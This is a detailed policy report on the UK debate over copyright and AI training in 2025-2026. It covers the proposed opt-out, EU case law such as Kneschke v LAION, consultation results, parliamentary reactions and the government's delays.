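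Proof that a developer used the song would not prove that it ignored a reservation, because the developer might have found an unreserved copy, bought a licence, or downloaded the song before the reservation took effect. A website's logs show which crawlers visited, if the crawlers identified themselves accurately. The publishers in the example could check their own logs but not those of the choir, the radio station or the lyric sites.

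Only the developer could have a full record of what it copied, from where and when. Unless it discloses that record, which is called input transparency, nobody outside the company can reliably check compliance. A short summary of the main data sources would not be enough, because publishers would need to search for their song and see the source and date of each copy. A developer could also let rights holders submit a fingerprint and receive a list of matches, without publishing the whole dataset. None of this is technically difficult for a company that has kept good records, but few have much reason to offer it voluntarily.

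ai@cam's *Forcing UK creatives to ‘opt out’ of AI training* (2025) reported that University of Cambridge researchers raised similar concerns during the consultation. They considered the opt-out difficult to enforce and said it was unclear how anyone would identify, label or erase the data of creators who had opted out. They recommended standardised licences and mandatory transparency about training data. Their judgement, as specialists in economics, policy and machine learning, is better evidence of missing procedures than of a technical barrier.

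### The opt-out in the EU

The best evidence of how an opt-out works in practice comes from the EU, which adopted one in 2019. Under Article 4 of its copyright directive, an opt-out must be express and, for online content, machine-readable. The UK government noted that it was still somewhat unclear which methods qualify.

The leading case on that question concerns a photograph. LAION, a German non-profit association, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description. To build it, LAION downloaded the images in 2021 and used software to check whether each one matched its description. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of the images, a preview of one of his pictures. His photo agency's website stated in ordinary English that it prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

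The Hamburg Regional Court rejected Kneschke's claim in 2024, but suggested that plain language might count as machine-readable because AI systems could now interpret it, according to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024). The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal in December 2025. It held that he had not shown that software could read the agency's notice in the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy, according to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) by CEPIC, the picture agencies' association. That reasoning leaves open whether the same notice would be valid today.

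If plain words counted as an opt-out, songwriters without technical help could write "no AI training" beside a song instead of using special code, but only on pages they could edit. Developers would have to find and interpret such sentences across billions of pages, which language models could probably do, at some cost.

Kneschke also lost because the appeal court found that German law's exception for scientific research covered LAION, even though commercial AI companies can use its dataset. That exception has no opt-out, so even a readable notice would not have won him the case. The UK's exception for non-commercial research has no opt-out either, and a technical standard could not add one.

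The German Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the court would have to refer any open questions of European law to the EU Court of Justice. The court has scheduled its decision for 17 December, Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports. The Hamburg appeal judgment was therefore still the latest ruling in early December 2026. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) called that judgment the first to examine in substance what a machine-readable reservation is in an AI context. It came more than six years after the EU adopted the directive.

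The opt-out may soon matter more in the EU. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a case between a Hungarian web publisher and Google. He considered the questions about training hypothetical and advised the judges not to answer them, but added that the data mining exception generally permits the free use of copyright works to train large language models (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges. If they eventually agree with him, European rights holders who object to training will depend heavily on opt-outs, and it is still unsettled what form a valid opt-out must take.

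EU regulators are trying to make the opt-out more practical. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and that they will identify and respect rights reservations in metadata. The European Commission has also consulted on which protocols developers should recognise. The UK government expected British rights holders to gain from these rules, since developers are likely to use the same technology in different countries.

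### What better tools could change

Most of this is technically possible, though nobody can make a notice pass from printed sheet music into a choir's recording, or recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it. A register could cover the choir's recording without any notice in the file, but no such register covers all songs yet, and building one would be a large administrative job. Collecting societies already have much of the information because they use it to pay royalties, although the Academy's complaints about missing metadata suggest that their records have many gaps.

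These societies would fill a register quickly by reserving rights collectively, and the law could apply each entry to every copy of the song. Developers would check the register before each training run and disclose what they had used. This system could probably work reasonably well for most professionally published songs, but it would be less reliable for unregistered songs and obscure cover versions. Crawlers that evade blocks and platforms that remove metadata would remain enforcement problems, for which many creative organisations wanted damages or other penalties.

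An opt-out would also cost developers money. CREATe concluded that it would be technically difficult, increase costs and create barriers for new companies, and recommended keeping the requirement for permission. Its submission mainly reviews evidence on research, licensing deals and open-source models, which doesn't settle how well a register would work. The Startup Coalition, which had no objection to AI training, gave some support to the point about cost, saying that many start-ups worried about the resources they would need to implement technical standards.

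Several developers of large models had a different criticism. They thought opting out could become easy, but that so many rights holders would then opt out that the exception would have little practical effect. The government accepted that this could happen. If opting out remained difficult, the result would be closer to Option 2, the exception with no opt-out, and small rights holders would be the most likely to lose control of their work. The government said it could not forecast the effects because it did not know how many works would remain available.

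## What the government did next

The first fight in Parliament was over amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a broad measure on the use of data that ministers were taking through both houses during the consultation. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed making AI developers disclose the copyright works they trained on. With that information, songwriters could have enforced their existing rights, whatever ministers decided about a copyright exception.

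In May 2025 Kidron also coordinated an open letter from more than 400 artists, as Bird & Bird reported. The Lords backed her disclosure amendment that month by 272 votes to 125. Ministers did not want to legislate on one part of the problem before settling the rest, and the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed the amendment. The Bill went back and forth between the houses several times. According to Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, the eventual compromise became sections 135 and 136 of the Act.

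The Act passed on 19 June 2025 and gave the government nine months to report on the use of copyright works in AI development, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). Ministers also had to publish an economic assessment of the four options and, in the meantime, a progress statement. The report had to cover technical tools, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing, enforcement and AI systems built abroad. The Act gave Kidron's supporters a deadline for the report but did not require developers to disclose anything.

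### What 11,500 responses showed

The progress statement came out in December 2025 with the first results of the consultation. The government had received just over 11,500 responses, about 10,100 of them through its online survey. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* (2025) gives the preferences of the online respondents:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| 1: a licence in all cases | 88% |
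| 0: no change to the law | 7% |
| 3: an exception with an opt-out | 3% |
| 2: an exception with no opt-out | 0.5% |

Roughly 8,900 responses supported Option 1 and 300 supported the government's own proposal. But more than 3,000 of all the responses were based on template letters circulated by organisations and individuals, and officials counted each of these responses separately.

The template responses alone do not explain the support for Option 1. Even if 3,000 of them had come through the online survey and all had backed Option 1, removing them would still leave it with about 83% of the remaining survey responses.

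A bigger limitation is that the respondents were self-selected. People who expected to lose from the proposal had a strong reason to reply, and their trade bodies encouraged them to. A response from UK Music, on behalf of a whole industry, counted the same as one from a single songwriter. The 88% therefore does not measure what the public thinks, or even what most songwriters think. It also does not show economic effects, because a policy that respondents dislike can still increase investment.

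The consultation results suggest that Option 3, the government's proposal, had failed as a compromise, since few respondents on either side considered it their first choice. Respondents from the technology sector favoured Options 2 and 3, but several developers of large models preferred an exception with no opt-out. Creative organisations mostly wanted no new exception.

The figures probably overstate the gap between Options 0 and 1. When the UK government later added the preferences of people who had replied by email, support for Option 0, leaving the law alone, rose to 10%. The government also found that many supporters of Option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted better enforcement, especially through transparency. Much of the 88% therefore wanted developers to be made to follow the existing licensing rule.

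### The Lords committee's report

In January 2026 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, spoke of a reset in evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was holding its own inquiry into AI and copyright. In its report of 6 March, the committee recommended that the government rule out a commercial data mining exception with an opt-out and take a "licensing-first" approach, according to Mishcon de Reya. It also wanted a legal duty on developers to disclose their training data in more detail than the summaries that EU law requires.

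The committee rejected the think tanks' comparison between AI training and human learning. The Music Publishers Association's *MPA Welcomes House of Lords Committee Report Supporting Creator Licensing for AI* quotes its reasons: training involves "perfect digital copies", and the resulting models make competing works at "superhuman speed and scale". The first reason is stronger in copyright law, which restricts copying but does not generally restrict how quickly works are made.

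The committee called training abroad the "elephant in the room". The publishers took its recommendation to mean that any AI service operating in the UK must follow UK copyright rules, wherever its developer trained the model. Such a rule would answer the supporters' argument about where training happens but, like Option 1, it would risk some developers keeping their models out of Britain.

A few days earlier, the Ivors Academy had made its case at the House of Lords, at an event on the future of music that it held with the publishers' association for the industry and policymakers. The publishers reported a clear consensus that AI innovation must protect and pay human creators through licensing. Both hosts already held that view, so the event is weak evidence of opinion in Parliament. It shows that songwriters and publishers were lobbying together while they disagreed over who should consent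 to a licensing deal.

### What changed in March 2026

The government published its report and economic assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. Kendall said in a written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out and that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

The reversal was limited. Ministers did not adopt Option 1, which most respondents had supported, or require developers to disclose their training data. They proposed to work with industry and experts to develop best practice on disclosure, which might inform later legislation. They also decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

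Lawyers disagreed about how much the government had ruled out. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concluded that it had shelved Option 3 and ruled out Option 2. Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) concluded that all the options remained open. Kendall's wording on the opt-out fits Osborne Clarke's reading better, since a government without a preferred option can still return to its earlier preference.

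Besides public opposition, the government cited "limited and uncertain" evidence and rapid changes in technology, litigation and foreign law. Rights holders and developers had reportedly begun more than 70 copyright cases over AI in American courts, most of them involving fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. A British exception would do less to attract developers if American courts allow unlicensed training, but the UK might look more attractive if they forbid it. Waiting for those rulings was a defensible choice, though it meanwhile left songwriters without the disclosure they had asked for.

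The economic problem was harder than measuring the two industries. Kendall put the creative industries' contribution at £146 billion and said that the AI sector was growing 23 times faster than the rest of the economy. Neither figure measures what a change in copyright law would add or take away. For that, ministers needed to know three things:

- how much AI training would move to the UK
- how many works rights holders would withhold under an opt-out
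- how much licensing income an exception would displace.

The government was unsure whether reform would bring significant investment, or how much the country would gain from that investment. The effect on songwriters' income was also uncertain, because developers and rights holders publish little about their licensing deals. This lack of evidence weakened the original case for Option 3, but it did not show that Option 1 would leave the country better off.

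Since 1988, UK law has given copyright to computer-generated works that have no human author. In the report, the government proposed to end this protection but keep copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. A company selling wholly AI-generated background music might then have no copyright in the composition, though the recording might keep a separate copyright. The company could still sell the tracks in competition with composers.

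### What the unchanged law leaves unsettled

Simmons & Simmons noted that a company that copies songs in the UK to train a commercial model still needs a licence. But DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) pointed out that the government's report did not settle whether AI training is lawful under UK copyright law. Developers can therefore still use the old arguments about temporary copies and foreign training.

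The licensing rule also affects companies unevenly. Large developers can avoid it by training their models abroad. British start-ups more often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection, and the government thought they were less able to move this work abroad. For example, a small British company adapting a music model to imitate brass bands would probably need licences for the recordings it copied, while the model's original American developer might have relied on fair use.

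Getty Images v Stability AI was the first British judgment on copyright and AI training, but it did not decide whether training infringes copyright, because Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial. According to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*, the High Court's ruling of November 2025 dealt only with secondary infringement. Secondary infringement means importing, possessing or dealing in an infringing copy that somebody else may have made, while knowing or having reason to believe that it infringes.

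Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, was itself an infringing copy. The court accepted that a trained model could be an "article" covered by the law, even if it was trained abroad. But to be an infringing copy, the model had to contain or reproduce a copyright work. The claim failed because there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did.

On this reasoning, a songwriter who objects to a foreign music generator on sale in Britain would need evidence that the model still contains the song, and proof that it was trained on the song would not be enough. The Munich court in GEMA's case against OpenAI accepted that lyrics in a model's output were evidence that it had memorised them, and a British claimant might try a similar argument. An output that reproduces a substantial part of a song could also infringe copyright. But if a model was trained on a song abroad and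 never reproduces it, neither claim would help the songwriter.

The High Court's reasoning may be overturned. Getty obtained permission to appeal in January 2026, according to PPC Land, and the appeal was pending when the government published its report in March. If the appeal court read "infringing copy" more widely, songwriters would have more power over models trained abroad without any new legislation.

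### The Academy's reaction, and Ireland

Neri welcomed the March decision but said that "avoiding the worst outcome is the first step", according to Music Week's *Music trade bodies welcome government's decision to ditch text & data mining*. He wanted the government to make AI companies license music, pay creators fairly, get their authorisation and be transparent with them. He also asked for new personality rights to protect songwriters and composers from deepfakes. He said 88% of respondents had called for stronger copyright and licensing, but did not mention that the figure covered only the online survey.

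UK Music urged ministers to rule out the opt-out for the rest of their time in office and warned them against any alternative exception that would harm creators. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* adds that "ruling out bad policy is not the same as establishing a good one". Other governments were considering different models. In December 2025, a working paper from an Indian government department proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, but require them to pay rights holders through collecting societies. Such a licence would meet the Academy's demand for payment but not its demand for consent. Australia said in October 2025 that it would not introduce a data mining exception, but was later reported to be planning an opt-out.

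The Academy also took its campaign to Ireland, where it had opened its first formal operation outside the UK earlier in 2026, according to Nialler9's *Ivors Academy calls on Irish government to back Dáil motion protecting songwriters*. Ireland began a six-month presidency of the Council of the EU in July, which gave its ministers some influence over the European agenda. After Neri appealed to the Irish prime minister, the Academy, the collecting society IMRO and the Screen Composers Guild of Ireland supported a motion in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament.

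Aengus Ó Snodaigh of Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, proposed the motion. It asked the government to lead European action on creators' rights and to legislate for licensing, transparency, fair pay and "opt-outs" (The Irish Times, *The Script singer accuses AI companies of copyright theft*, 2026). By supporting the motion, the Academy backed a demand for opt-outs in Ireland four months after it had welcomed the end of the British plan for an opt-out.

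The two positions are more compatible than they look. EU law already contains a data mining exception, and Complete Music Update's *Music community calls on Irish government to use EU presidency* (2026) noted that many people consider its opt-out unfit for purpose. A better opt-out gives songwriters more control where an exception already exists, but the UK proposal would have reduced their control by introducing a new exception along with the opt-out. Still, the motion's wording differs noticeably from the Council of Music Makers' rule that consent must be opt-in.

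The Dáil adopted the motion unanimously, according to *Motion to protect copyright of Irish artists* (Glynn, 2026). During the debate, Niamh Smyth, the minister responsible for AI, had called creators' concerns "legitimate". The motion asked for legislation but did not change the law.

### Delays after March

The government replied to the Lords committee on 15 May 2026, according to UK Parliament's record of the response, and confirmed that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, welcomed this, saying that the opt-out would have been "unworkable" and unfair to individual rights holders, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). But the government offered no immediate legislation. Walker Morris' *Creative Industries under threat* (2026) summarised its commitments as further consultations,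 taskforces and reviews.

Ministers came closest to discussing a legal duty of disclosure in August. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to identify the copyright works they had used, in enough detail for creators to enforce their rights and negotiate licences. It passed 10,000 signatures, the number that obliges the government to respond. On 27 August the government said its review of creator control would consider such proposals, and that any requirement would have to be useful, workable and proportionate. It did not commit to legislating. More than a year after the Lords voted for Kidron's amendment, ministers were still asking what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

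By autumn the government was also falling behind on the four areas of work Kendall had announced in March. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask about the government's progress.

| Area | What Kendall promised in March | Position by October |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or likeness) | A consultation in the summer | The summer had passed, and Dinenage asked when the consultation would open. |
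| Labelling of AI-generated content | A taskforce on best practice, with an interim report in the autumn | UK Music reported that the taskforce existed. Dinenage asked whether the interim report was still due that autumn. |
| Creator control and transparency | A review of technical tools, standards and best practice on disclosure | The government was still consulting experts in August, and Dinenage asked for a publication date. |
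| Independent creators | A working group on whether government should help them license their work | The government said in August that it was setting the group up. |

Dinenage's first question was which department was now responsible for AI and copyright, as ministers had recently reorganised the government's departments. The answer was unclear because Kendall's statement in March had come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the petition response in August came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Murray worked in the culture department. Dinenage asked him to answer by 30 October.

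The missing review matters most to the Academy's case because it covers disclosure of training data. Researchers were also pressing the government. Shortly before the March report, *(Still) Waiting for Clear Paths Forward* (Lacy and Collett, 2026) described continuing disquiet in the creative sector. In December 2026 Clementine Collett, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, was among those quoted in a new call for AI developers to disclose their training data.
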